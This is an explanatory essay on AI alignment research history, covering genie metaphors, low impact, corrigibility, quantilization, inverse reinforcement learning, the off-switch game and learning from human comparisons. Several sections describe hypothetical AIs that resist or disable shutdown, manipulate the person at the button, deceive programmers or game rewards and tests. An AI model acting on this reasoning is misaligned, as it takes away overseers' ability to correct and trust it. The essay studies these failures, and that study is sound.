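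The Outcome Pump belongs in the top row. Fred's friend, who knows which box holds the diamond, belongs near the bottom. However, Arbital recommends that the machine usually tell Fred about the other box and let him choose.

A higher grade is not always safer. A machine with a good model of its programmers is better able to deceive them if something else goes wrong, and a goal that depends on such a model is harder to train. Users may also stop checking the results. Arbital contrasts a genie that is right 99% of the time with one that is right 99.999999% of the time. The first will make about ten mistakes in 1,000 orders and the second will probably make none in a million, but after twenty good results a user could easily mistake the first for the second.

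For these reasons Arbital also describes a "behaviorist genie", which is allowed to understand matter well enough to invent new technology but not to model human minds in any detail. Loosemore had found it absurd that a machine could be brilliant at everything except understanding people, but MIRI considered building one deliberately so that it would be bad at manipulating its users. The users would then have to do more of the checking themselves.

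### Two strawberries

Yudkowsky used strawberries for two tests. In *Goal-concept identification*, he asked how to tell an AGI to fetch a strawberry, "and not a fake plastic strawberry either". This tests only whether people can convey a goal, not whether the AGI avoids side effects. To train the machine, one person might hold up strawberries and other objects while another presses a button for each strawberry. "Strawberry" and "whatever makes that person press the button" fit the training equally well, and a machine that learned the latter goal could pursue it by manipulating the person with the button.

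The better-known test is to make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, though not their molecules, put them on a plate and do nothing else. Nobody knows how to copy a strawberry cell by cell, so a machine that does it must be very capable. Doing this particular useless task shows that its makers can direct it. Stopping afterwards shows that it is corrigible or that it understands very precisely what people mean by doing nothing. MIRI wanted a test that avoided deep moral questions but still included the main technical obstacles to using an AI once, for an enormous task, and surviving.

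Commenters on LessWrong criticized every part of the task of copying a strawberry and doing "nothing else". One pointed out that an AI that cared about people might fail, since it would have to stand by while nearly two people died every second. Others found "nothing else" too vague, because the AI would have to get the atoms from somewhere and would probably have to invent new technology. The goal might also be unusually hard to instil. One critic thought it would be easier to train an AI to fill the future with dogs, because people already care about dogs, while no known mind cares only about copying a strawberry once.

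These objections show that failing the test would not prove an AI dangerous. But they do not help anyone who wants a powerful machine to carry out one order and then stop, which was the situation MIRI had in mind. The MIRI staff member who explained its change of target wrote that he had since given up on this plan. He no longer thought alignment was tractable enough for it, and wanted people to halt AI development instead.

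### Low impact

The user of the Outcome Pump could not list every bad side effect in advance. A low-impact machine would avoid all large effects, or ask about them first, so it could avoid the bad ones without knowing which they are. This relaxes the assumption that a safe wish needs a whole morality. By Yudkowsky's account, the hope was that "big impact" would be a much simpler idea than "bad impact". Arbital's *Limited AGI* describes low impact as partly alignment and partly limitation, because a successful penalty on impact would leave the machine with no preference for carrying out large plans.

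A machine that minimizes its impact is still optimizing something, so the same kind of problem arises. It might freeze everything within reach so that nothing changes, or alter people's brains so that they do not notice their cars are pink. It might also undo the benefits of its own work. If it cures a patient who would otherwise have died, it could then kill the patient to bring the world closer to how it would have been without the cure.

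"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a June 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others, raised the same concern for machine learning researchers. In its example, a robot told to move a box across a room knocks over a vase in its path because its instructions don't mention the vase. The paper suggested penalizing changes to the environment, much as MIRI did, but its example could be studied in a laboratory.

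*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a small computer game in which an agent has to reach a goal and a box is in the way. The shortest route pushes the box permanently into a corner, while a longer one leaves it movable. Suppose, using invented scores, that reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step loses 1. A short route of 5 steps scores 45 and a long one of 7 steps scores 43, so the agent traps the box. With a penalty of more than 2 points for trapping the box, the agent would take the longer route.

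That penalty is hard to define without mentioning boxes. Starting in 2018, researchers at DeepMind tried penalizing an agent for making situations unreachable if they would have stayed reachable had it done nothing. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) develops a related method, attainable utility preservation, which penalizes changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. An agent that traps the box can no longer move it elsewhere, so the penalty applies even if nobody thought of the box.

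These measures improved on a simple count of changes, but researchers tested them mostly in simulated worlds far simpler than a city full of cars. Designers also have to choose which abilities count and what the machine should compare its actions with. By 2025 a less ambitious safeguard was closer to practical use. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), suggests that an agent could ask its user before taking consequential actions, such as making an expensive purchase. MIRI's proposal also included this safeguard, which leaves the definition of "consequential" to ordinary judgement.

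### Corrigibility

A wish in the old stories is usually final. A corrigible machine would instead let people interrupt it, but nearly any goal gives a machine a reason to prevent interruption. The 2014 MIRI paper "Corrigibility" studied the simplest version of this problem, a machine with a shutdown button.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine values finishing its job at 10 points. If shutting down when someone presses the button is worth 0, it will try to prevent the press. If shutting down is worth 20, it will try to get the button pressed, perhaps by frightening its user. Setting both at 10 makes it indifferent, but then it has no reason to keep the button working. If it builds a helper robot and would lose a tenth of a point by connecting the robot to the button, it will leave the robot unconnected. Yudkowsky raised the same issue in the pink cars example, where the abort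 button has to stop any tiny machines the AI has released as well as the AI itself.

Soares and his co-authors found that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements. The Emergency Regret Button on the Outcome Pump resembles the first setting, since the pump works to prevent anyone from pressing the button. Russell's group soon tried another approach, a machine unsure of its own goal, which gives it a reason to accept correction.

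Of the three properties, corrigibility has had the clearest influence. Shah and colleagues take their definition from the MIRI paper, which they cite, but they hope to train the property into a system through the choice of examples and rewards rather than adopt the paper's method. For instance, they would reward the system for volunteering information that its user would want. They expect pressure against corrigibility, since an agent that keeps checking with people is less convenient than one that works alone. The MIRI paper's method, searching for a utility function that guarantees the behaviour, did not become the usual way to pursue corrigibility.

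### Quantilization

Mild optimization means a machine does the job reasonably well and then stops optimizing. The idea relaxes the assumption that the machine's search is practically unlimited. A low-impact machine is not mild if it optimizes as hard as possible to push its impact towards zero.

An obvious design is a satisficer, which accepts any plan that scores above some threshold. But a plan to build a second machine that maximizes the score would also pass. In "Quantilizers", a paper from late 2015, Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a design that might avoid this. It has three steps:

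1. Start from a distribution of ordinary plans, for example one that gives each plan the probability that a person would carry it out.
2. Rank the plans by how well they score on the stated goal.
3. Choose at random from the best fraction q, keeping the plans' relative probabilities.

The fire from the earlier section shows how it works if each outcome is treated as a plan and the goal is the mother's distance from the building. The first row of the table below gives her chances without the pump. With q = 0.01, the best 1% is made up of the 0.01% chance of an explosion and 0.99% from rescues. Dividing each by 1% gives a 1% chance of an explosion and a 99% chance of a rescue. With the distance wish, the pump gave a 91% chance of an explosion.

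| q | Stays inside | Rescued | Thrown out by an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 98.99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The wish is as bad as before, and the machine still has no instruction to keep the mother alive. Rescue is the more likely outcome because it is much more common than an explosion and the machine does not have to choose the greatest distance. This works only if q is about right, since at 0.0001 the quantilizer always blows up the building.

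Taylor proved a general bound. Let P(a) be the ordinary probability of plan a, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) a hidden cost that is never negative. Selecting the best fraction q can multiply the probability of any plan by at most 1/q, so:

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every plan, and therefore expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under P)/q

According to MIRI, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of actions does at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as picking from the ordinary distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much. These limits hold even if nobody knows what the hidden harm is. In the fire example, the probability of an explosion rises from 0.01% to 1%, exactly the 100-fold limit.

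Ryan Carey explains in *When to use quantilization* (2019) why randomness is essential. A machine that always chooses its single best plan may choose one that people would attempt once in a million cases. If all the hidden harm is in that plan, the expected harm rises a millionfold. Subtracting points for unusual plans does not help, since a machine that maximizes the adjusted score still chooses one plan. Taylor showed that quantilization scores at least as well on the stated goal as any other strategy with the same limit on how much it can raise a plan's probability.

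The limit also applies to benefits. If one ordinary plan in a million would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds such a plan at most once in 10,000 attempts. Lowering q to one in a million could make the cure certain, but would also allow disasters that people cause once in a million attempts. In the fire example, if rescue had been as rare as 0.001%, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have been fairly harmless but nearly useless, because it would have left the mother inside 98.9% of the time.

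Carey also found that quantilization gives the best guarantee when hidden effects can only be bad. If their harm has a fixed limit, picking the plan with the best score may work just as well. If hidden effects can be enormously good or enormously bad, the only safe policy is to imitate people, because a quantilizer might discard ordinary plans whose unnoticed benefits had offset the harm. He thought it was unclear whether any important real task met the conditions for using quantilization.

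Quantilizing each step of a plan separately causes another problem. Suppose a theft needs ten unusual steps, each of which a person would take 1% of the time, so the ordinary probability of all ten is one in 10²⁰. A quantilizer that chooses a whole plan with q = 0.01 raises that to at most one in 10¹⁸. A machine that quantilizes each step with the same q could make every step, and therefore the theft, certain. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and shows that a computer can find the resulting policy efficiently, but it must assume that the harms are independent. A theft that does harm only after all ten steps does not fit that assumption well.

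Quantilization also depends on the ordinary plans being mostly safe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, then asks where a trusted heap would come from. The same question affects Taylor's answer to the problem with satisficers. A quantilizer will rarely hand its job to a maximizer as long as people rarely do so, but that protection would be weak in an office where staff already pass most of their work to powerful software.

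Language models, which learn to imitate human writing, could supply the heap of plans. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building a quantilizer by sampling from a suitable model of this general kind. A simple approximation draws 100 plans and keeps the best. Any given plan is at most 100 times as likely to appear in the sample as in a single draw, so the same bound holds. In the fire example, this gives a 1% chance of an explosion and a 63% chance of rescue. Training a single system to behave this way is harder, and a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, still calls it an open problem.

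Researchers have used quantilization mostly as a theoretical tool, and LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes it the same way. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies it to agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses it alongside other decision rules, and redefines it to remove the arbitrary choice between plans with equal scores. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) cites Taylor and looks for other ways to avoid maximizing.

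In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues are less optimistic about quantilizers, which they expect to reduce performance too much to be worth using because they weaken all of an agent's planning, good and bad. They see more promise in limiting how far ahead a system learns to plan, while an overseer rewards each step that looks sensible. A coding agent trained this way has less incentive to write easy tests early on so that its later code will pass. Of the methods they discuss for limiting optimization, this was the notable one that researchers had tested in frontier systems.

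### Which ideas came from the genie?

MIRI's 2014 agenda was mostly about how an ideal agent should reason, including how it should handle uncertainty about mathematics and trust its own successors. It also covered corrigibility and learning human values, but included little about tasks like painting cars. The July 2016 agenda was about machine learning and overlapped with "Concrete Problems", which had appeared the month before.

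| Concern | MIRI, July 2016 | "Concrete Problems", June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage outside the task | Impact measures | Avoiding negative side effects |
| Satisfying the measure without doing the task | Environmental goals, mild optimization | Avoiding reward hacking |
| Judging work that is hard or costly to check | Informed oversight | Scalable oversight |
| Situations unlike the training examples | Identifying ambiguity, conservative concepts | Robustness to distributional shift |
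| Seeking power or resisting shutdown | Averting instrumental incentives | No separate problem |
| Accidents while learning | No separate problem | Safe exploration |

MIRI's list has a documented connection with the genie metaphor. According to Arbital, making "a safe genie" involves low impact, mild optimization and conservatism. Yudkowsky's page of March 2016 lists all three among the open problems in building a genie that would just paint the cars pink, and he co-wrote the agenda that included them four months later. The list then reached other laboratories. *AI Safety Gridworlds* cites both of MIRI's agendas, as well as the papers "Corrigibility" and "Quantilizers".

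The case that the genie metaphor influenced "Concrete Problems" is weaker. Christiano co-wrote the paper and had been arguing with Yudkowsky about genies since at least 2015, so he could easily have brought those ideas to it. But anyone who builds robots would worry about one breaking a vase, even without a story about wishes. The two lists are as likely to overlap because they address the same problem as because they draw on the same metaphor.

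Resemblance to Arbital's genie can also be misleading in later work. Shah and colleagues recommend a similar approach called "bounded autonomy", in which AI systems carry out well-defined tasks with a fixed set of resources. However, they cite Eric Drexler, who proposed in 2019 that people develop AI as a collection of specialized services. Drexler's proposal does not require a genie that is powerful enough to remake the world but has to limit what it does.

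## Machines that infer what people want, 2016–2022

People have to give a machine even a limited order as words or numbers, and they may leave something out. Russell's group at Berkeley tried a different response to the problem of wishes being granted literally, one that doesn't require a complete statement of the wish. The machine starts out unsure what people want and learns it from what they do.

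Russell often used old stories to explain the problem. His undated slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, list three orders that could go wrong ("Calculate pi", "Make paper clips", "Cure cancer") and compare them to the sorcerer's apprentice, King Midas and the genie's three wishes. In *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, Conn (2016) quotes him as saying that a good robot would have asked Midas whether he meant his food, drink and relatives too, and suggested that he point at an object and say a magic word whenever he wanted gold. Russell told her that what people ask for is "evidence for what we really want, but it's not ground truth".

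In 2004 Yudkowsky advised people to trust a genie only if it attended to their volition and not just their decision. Russell's group later tried to express mathematically the problem of how a machine could find out what a person wants.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each thing that can happen, and a machine learns behaviour that earns a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine starts with a person's behaviour and works out which reward function would explain it, assuming that the person is acting well by their own standards.

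Russell wrote about inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng defined the problem in 2000. Yudkowsky's post about the Outcome Pump appeared in 2007, so it cannot have suggested the method. At most, the LessWrong posts could have given people a reason to apply it to very powerful machines. But the Berkeley papers mostly begin with Midas or Wiener instead, although one paper about off switches also takes a problem from MIRI.

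Suppose a woman walks ten minutes to a café every morning although she has tea at home. If she is choosing well, she may value the coffee more than the tea and the ten minutes, or she may like the walk or the person behind the counter. A reward function that gives every outcome the same number also fits, since it makes any behaviour as good as any other. Many reward functions usually fit the observed behaviour, and early methods used a rule of thumb to choose one.

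The method has worked on narrow tasks. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about Russell's research programme, gives the example of engineers who built a model of helicopter flight with a few unknown numbers, then worked out those numbers from a skilled pilot's flying. Inferring everything a person wants is harder. The blogger had spent the day rewriting the post while cursing at the keyboard, and wondered whether a machine would conclude that this was what he wanted most. Someone has to write the rules a machine uses to separate a person's wishes from their mistakes, and those rules can also be wrong.

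Other researchers worked on "value learning" before the Berkeley group published its own version. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) cites Daniel Dewey's 2011 suggestion that an agent could learn moral facts by machine learning, much as it learns other facts. In Armstrong's model, the agent assigns probabilities to different sets of values and revises those probabilities as information comes in. The title refers to the danger that an agent whose present values affect what it learns may try to influence the result.

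### A game for two players

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two flaws in using the older method to align a machine with a person. First, a robot that learns how much its owner likes coffee could adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. Designers can easily fix this by giving the robot the permanent aim of serving its owner. Second, the method assumes people behave as though nobody were learning from them. Someone who makes coffee efficiently won't show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do about a pot left on the hot plate.

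They therefore treated the problem as a game with two players:

1. The person's reward depends on a parameter θ (theta), which describes what they want. The person knows θ and the robot does not, but both know how likely each value of θ was at the start.
2. At each turn both players see the state of the world, choose their actions and see what the other did.
3. The robot's payoff is the person's reward, so it does well only if the person does.

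The robot has a reason to learn and the person has a reason to teach, though neither has been told to. In an example from the paper, each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, in any mixture. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples, and the robot initially thinks every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude from this that θ is below 0.5, perhaps far below, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00 together, the robot infers that the person values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 at the start and gains 4.1 later.

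Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the principal–agent problem, in which an employee has desires of their own. They assume that a robot has no such desires and that misalignment comes entirely from its lack of information. But such a robot may still be too limited to represent what its user cares about, which was the problem Shapiro and Shachter studied in 2002.

The solution also assumes that the two players can coordinate perfectly in advance. If the person means "I like both" by making one of each and the robot takes it to mean something else, the advantage disappears. The games also take a lot of computation to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solved larger ones, including one in which a robot helps someone cook a recipe it has to guess. The person sometimes waits instead of adding an ingredient, because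 the wrong ingredient might mislead the robot. The researchers thought they were still far from solving value alignment in the real world.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to MIRI's shutdown problem. MIRI had tried adjusting the machine's utility function, which at best made the machine indifferent to being switched off. The Berkeley group instead made the machine unsure of the person's utility function and let it treat a press of the switch as information about what the person wanted.

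In the off-switch game, the robot can take an action immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the robot's uncertainty about the action's value as an earlier move by Nature, which picks that value. The person knows the value, but the robot knows only how likely each value is.

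Suppose, with invented numbers, that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The robot's three choices then have these expected values:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting for a rational person: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6

Waiting is best because the person stops the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot certain of +10 gets 10 by acting and 10 by waiting, so it gains nothing by leaving the off switch enabled.

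That robot has a reason to disable the switch if the person might make a mistake. The last column below assumes the person chooses wrongly 10% of the time.

| The robot's belief | Act at once | Switch off | Wait, person never errs | Wait, person errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −20 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 99% chance of +10, 1% of −20 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| Certain of +10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

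The unsure robot still waits, and would stop only if the person erred more than about 43% of the time. For the robot in the second row, that threshold is about 2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead modeled people as making most of their mistakes when little is at stake, but found the same pattern. Deferring can also be wrong. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

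Making the robot as unsure as possible does not solve this, because a robot that underrates its own knowledge keeps asking about things it could have decided itself. The loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. *The Off-Switch Game* concludes that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to people who reason imperfectly and communicate their preferences. It proves that uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave the switch alone, but not that it is sufficient. In the first row of the table, waiting would be worth −1 if the person chose by tossing a coin, so the robot would do better to switch itself off.

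### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot learns about its objective only from the person at the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that if the robot had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, which sets out Yudkowsky's objection, argues that a sufficiently advanced machine would have reason to do this.

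The blog post on Russell's programme illustrates the objection with an AI that has three theories: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the switch. The AI rules out blue and considers the other two theories equally likely. Suppose that filling the world with the right object scores 100 and the wrong object 0, and that people left to themselves would achieve 60 by the standard of whichever theory is right. (The scores are invented.)

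| Option | If red paperclips are right | If yellow staples are right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make only red paperclips | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Make half of each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Let people switch it off | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Stay on, find out, then make the right one | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without the last option, the AI accepts shutdown because people, though worse than it is at making either object, will at least aim at the right goal. With the last option, it stays on, questions people until it has learned all it can, and then stops deferring to them. An AI that expects to learn this later already has a reason to resist shutdown.

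If programmers tried to prevent this by making the AI believe that it could never learn the right goal, it would learn nothing about that goal from people's behaviour and would have no reason to defer to them. Arbital concludes that such an AI would average over its theories and act on the result as if it were a fixed goal.

In the example, people want neither paperclips nor staples. If one of the AI's theories were right, an AI that stayed on and learned which one was right would give people what they wanted, and shutting it down would be a mistake. The objection therefore assumes that the AI's theories, or its rules for learning from people, are wrong in a way that more evidence cannot correct. That is a strong assumption about a particular design, but it is reasonable when planning for failure, because people want an off switch mainly for cases where the designers got something wrong.

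The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* said that nobody knows how to put this kind of uncertainty into modern AI. Russell replied that this was true only of deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program. In response, Yudkowsky agreed that people could train some systems to pursue simple goals in artificial worlds, but said that nobody could point such a system at the paperclips in a room rather than their image on a webcam.

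Russell also rejected the complaint that a machine which learns values only moves the problem back a step. He argued by analogy that if someone is asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number, writing down a method and proving it correct is real progress over guessing. Yudkowsky accepted that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, but denied that this helps with shutdown. He argued that if the rule is right, nobody needs the off switch, and if it is wrong, the machine will still prefer to finish learning and then act.

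Russell maintained that the AI would let people switch it off for the reasons in the original paper, since it would begin with a weak opinion and gradually become more certain. This answer works well early on, when people know much more than the machine about what they want. It is less reassuring later, because the second row of the off-switch table applies to any confident robot, whether or not its confidence is justified. Arbital calls for a much stranger machine, one that expects its reasoning about its goal to go wrong even after it has considered everything. According to the site, nobody knows how to build one.

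### A stated wish as evidence

A machine can also learn what people want from their instructions, if it does not treat them as final. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to the reward function itself. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, designs a robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function doesn't account for it. A robot that takes the function literally may drive into lava if it lies on the shortest route.

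Rob could avoid this by considering the situations Alice had in mind. There was no lava in them, so a reward function that penalized lava would have produced the same behaviour as the one she wrote. Her silence therefore says nothing about whether she minds lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this as a probability:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in the training world)

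Here β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot infers what she probably wanted from what she wrote. They compare this to ordinary conversation, where "some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

Rob may still cross the lava even when he knows that he doesn't know its value. In an example with invented numbers, a short route is worth 8, not counting its one square of lava, and a long route without lava is worth 6. Rob thinks the lava might be worth −10, 0 or +10, each equally likely. The lava is worth 0 on average, so the short route still looks better. If Rob compares the worst cases instead, the short route is worth −2 and the long one 6, so he takes the long route. The researchers' robot avoided the lava because it also planned for bad cases.

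They tested the method in grid worlds where 5% of the test squares were lava and none of the training squares were. The robot that treated its reward as evidence entered lava less often than the literal robot. It also handled a form of reward hacking in which two sensors agreed during training but disagreed about lava. It went to the target that both sensors recognized. In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava, only raw measurements with 50 dimensions, but it still avoided most of the lava. It did worse when its reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

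A robot that avoids whatever its designer did not consider will also avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the robot should eventually ask its designer instead. They considered only simple reward functions, which add up weighted features, and said the method would fail if none of the possible reward functions was close to the true one.

An Outcome Pump built this way would treat "far from the building" as a clue to what the user wants. The user was imagining the mother walking out or someone carrying her out, and in those cases distance and safety go together. The user did not have an explosion in mind, so the distance measure is poor evidence that they would want one. The pump would not need a complete list of the user's values to become cautious, but it would need to consider the possibility that the mother's health matters.

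### When leaving something out is certain to do harm

In his 2014 comment on Edge, Russell warned that a machine will often set variables that its objective leaves out to extreme values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which also begins with the story of King Midas, works out conditions under which this must eventually harm the person who gave the objective.

Their example is a website that recommends content, whose designer cares equally about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Because space and attention are limited, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity take more effort and money to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer tells the machine to maximize only revenue and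 engagement. The amounts below are invented to fit that limit, and none can be negative.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Machine's score | Designer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The machine helps at first because the site had too little revenue and engagement. It then makes things worse while its own score keeps rising. A designer who looked only at the early results would think the objective was good.

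The theorem covers any number of attributes. The person's utility increases with each of them, and the machine's objective increases with each one that it includes but leaves at least one out. The machine keeps optimizing as far as the limits of the world allow. If two conditions hold, the person's utility will eventually fall below any level anyone cares to name, whichever attributes the objective includes:

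1. The world cannot change without limit in any direction and remain both possible and acceptable. In mathematical terms, the set of possible states with at least a given utility is compact, and this holds for every level of utility.
2. At least one attribute that the objective leaves out can fall far enough. The lower the chosen level of utility, the lower that attribute must be able to go.

Diminishing returns can produce the first condition. As revenue grows, each extra pound matters less to the designer, but earning it may still reduce diversity by as much as before, or more. In the earlier factory and town example, rising costs protected the town because the machine's own objective was highest at six units of water. The theorem excludes that case by assuming that more is always better under the machine's objective. It also doesn't cover a machine that stops early.

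Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examined two remedies. The first is for the machine to hold everything outside its objective constant, so that any improvement in a properly chosen objective would also make people better off. This is the idea behind low impact, but it remains hard to do when the set of attributes is large and unknown. The second is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals to include whatever now matters most. This works in their model if the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world too much between revisions. Wiener had made much the same point in 1960, when he warned about machines that act too fast for people to intervene. People must also remain able to revise the objective, which raises the off-switch problem again.

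### Learning from comparisons

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used a simpler method than the cooperative game, and this was the method that spread. People looked at two short clips of a machine's behaviour and chose the better one, instead of writing a reward function or demonstrating a task. Christiano, who had argued with Yudkowsky about genies, was the first author.

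The training has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The machine tries things, and people compare pairs of clips.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts people's choices.
3. The machine learns behaviour that the reward model scores highly, which produces new clips to compare.

A common formula for the prediction is:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

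If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. If they choose B more often than predicted, training moves the scores closer together or reverses them. Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to judge. The reward model saves them much of that work by scoring clips that no person has seen. People can also compare results they could not easily describe, which is useful for tasks such as scrambling an egg.

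OpenAI applied the method to language in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Its language model GPT-3 had learned to continue text, which is different from doing what a user asks. OpenAI had people compare answers to the same prompts, then used reinforcement learning to train the model to give the kind of answers they preferred. It called the result InstructGPT and described the aim as making models act "in accordance with the user's intention". InstructGPT followed explicit constraints in instructions more reliably than GPT-3, and the people who compared their answers found InstructGPT's more appropriate.

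Each approach rejects different parts of the genie picture:

| Assumption of the Outcome Pump | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Learning from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The goal comes from outside | Keeps it: designers give the robot the aim of serving a person | Keeps it: people's choices supply the reward |
| The goal is fixed | Keeps the aim fixed but lets the robot revise what it thinks the person wants | Lets the reward change while people keep comparing |
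| The search is practically unlimited | Keeps it in theory, since both players find the best strategy | Drops it: training explores only part of what is possible |
| The machine and the user share no background | Drops it in part: the robot starts with a range of likely rewards | Drops it for language models, which learn from human writing first |
| There is only one wish | Drops it: the person can keep teaching | Drops it during training |

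The reward is still a proxy objective, because the model learns which of two results people choose after looking at both. If a good rescue and a faked one look the same on camera, people can't tell them apart. The robot that held a block in front of a slot, so that the block seemed to be inside, had exploited the same weakness. InstructGPT's stated aim was to follow the user's intent, but it was trained on the choices of labellers hired by OpenAI. When a user's wishes conflict with the labellers' preferences, the training favours the labellers' preferences.

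Learning from comparisons also lacks the main safety feature of the off-switch game. The machine in the 2017 paper maximizes the reward the model predicts, and the procedure does not require it to consider how wrong the prediction might be or to wait for a person when it is unsure. Researchers can add such a requirement, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* warns against using learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

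By 2026, AI companies routinely used human comparisons, or methods derived from them, to train chatbots. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning remained mostly a way to state the problem precisely and test ideas on small examples. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) still assumes that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly. It treats a reward inferred from people's choices as another proxy, which an agent may optimize instead of what its designer wanted.

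## How the word spread, divided and drew criticism, 2016–2026

MIRI was writing about "AI alignment" by 2016, but Christiano still called his subject "AI control" and kept a blog under that name. He changed terms in 2017 after an email discussion with people from MIRI, and by 2018 he had renamed the blog "AI Alignment". Someone in the email discussion had proposed using "alignment" for what Bostrom calls the second principal–agent problem, how an AI's developers can make sure it serves them. Christiano later thought he had misunderstood the proposal.

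In April 2018 Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, started the Alignment Newsletter, which summarized new research. The Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion linked to LessWrong, followed in July. Wikipedia's editors replaced the heading "motivation control" with "alignment" in April 2020, and in October Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* brought the word to general readers. An early part of the book covers software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and that critics accused of racial bias. A reader who learned the word from Christian would therefore apply it to court software, though MIRI had defined it for smarter-than-human systems.

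By the early 2020s OpenAI had an alignment team led by Jan Leike, and DeepMind was publishing papers on the subject. In 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, which it trained on people's comparisons of model outputs, as a step towards aligning language models with their users. Language Log's *Alignment* reprints the announcement of a special track on alignment at the 2026 meeting of AAAI, a large AI conference. The track's topics include superintelligence, regulation, the fair distribution of risks, and ways for affected communities to help choose the values AI systems follow.

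A LessWrong commenter who traced these steps concluded that nearly every current use of "AI alignment" descends at least partly from MIRI. The careers of the people involved make this believable. Christiano, for example, argued with Yudkowsky about genies and later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. But the word spread much more widely than any particular definition of it.

### Four definitions and a letter

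In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) called an AI aligned with its operator, H, if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". He compared it to a human assistant who tries hard to help but sometimes makes mistakes. An assistant who buys apples because they think H likes them is still aligned, even if H prefers oranges. Learning H's tastes would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned. An aligned AI could also build an unaligned one by mistake.

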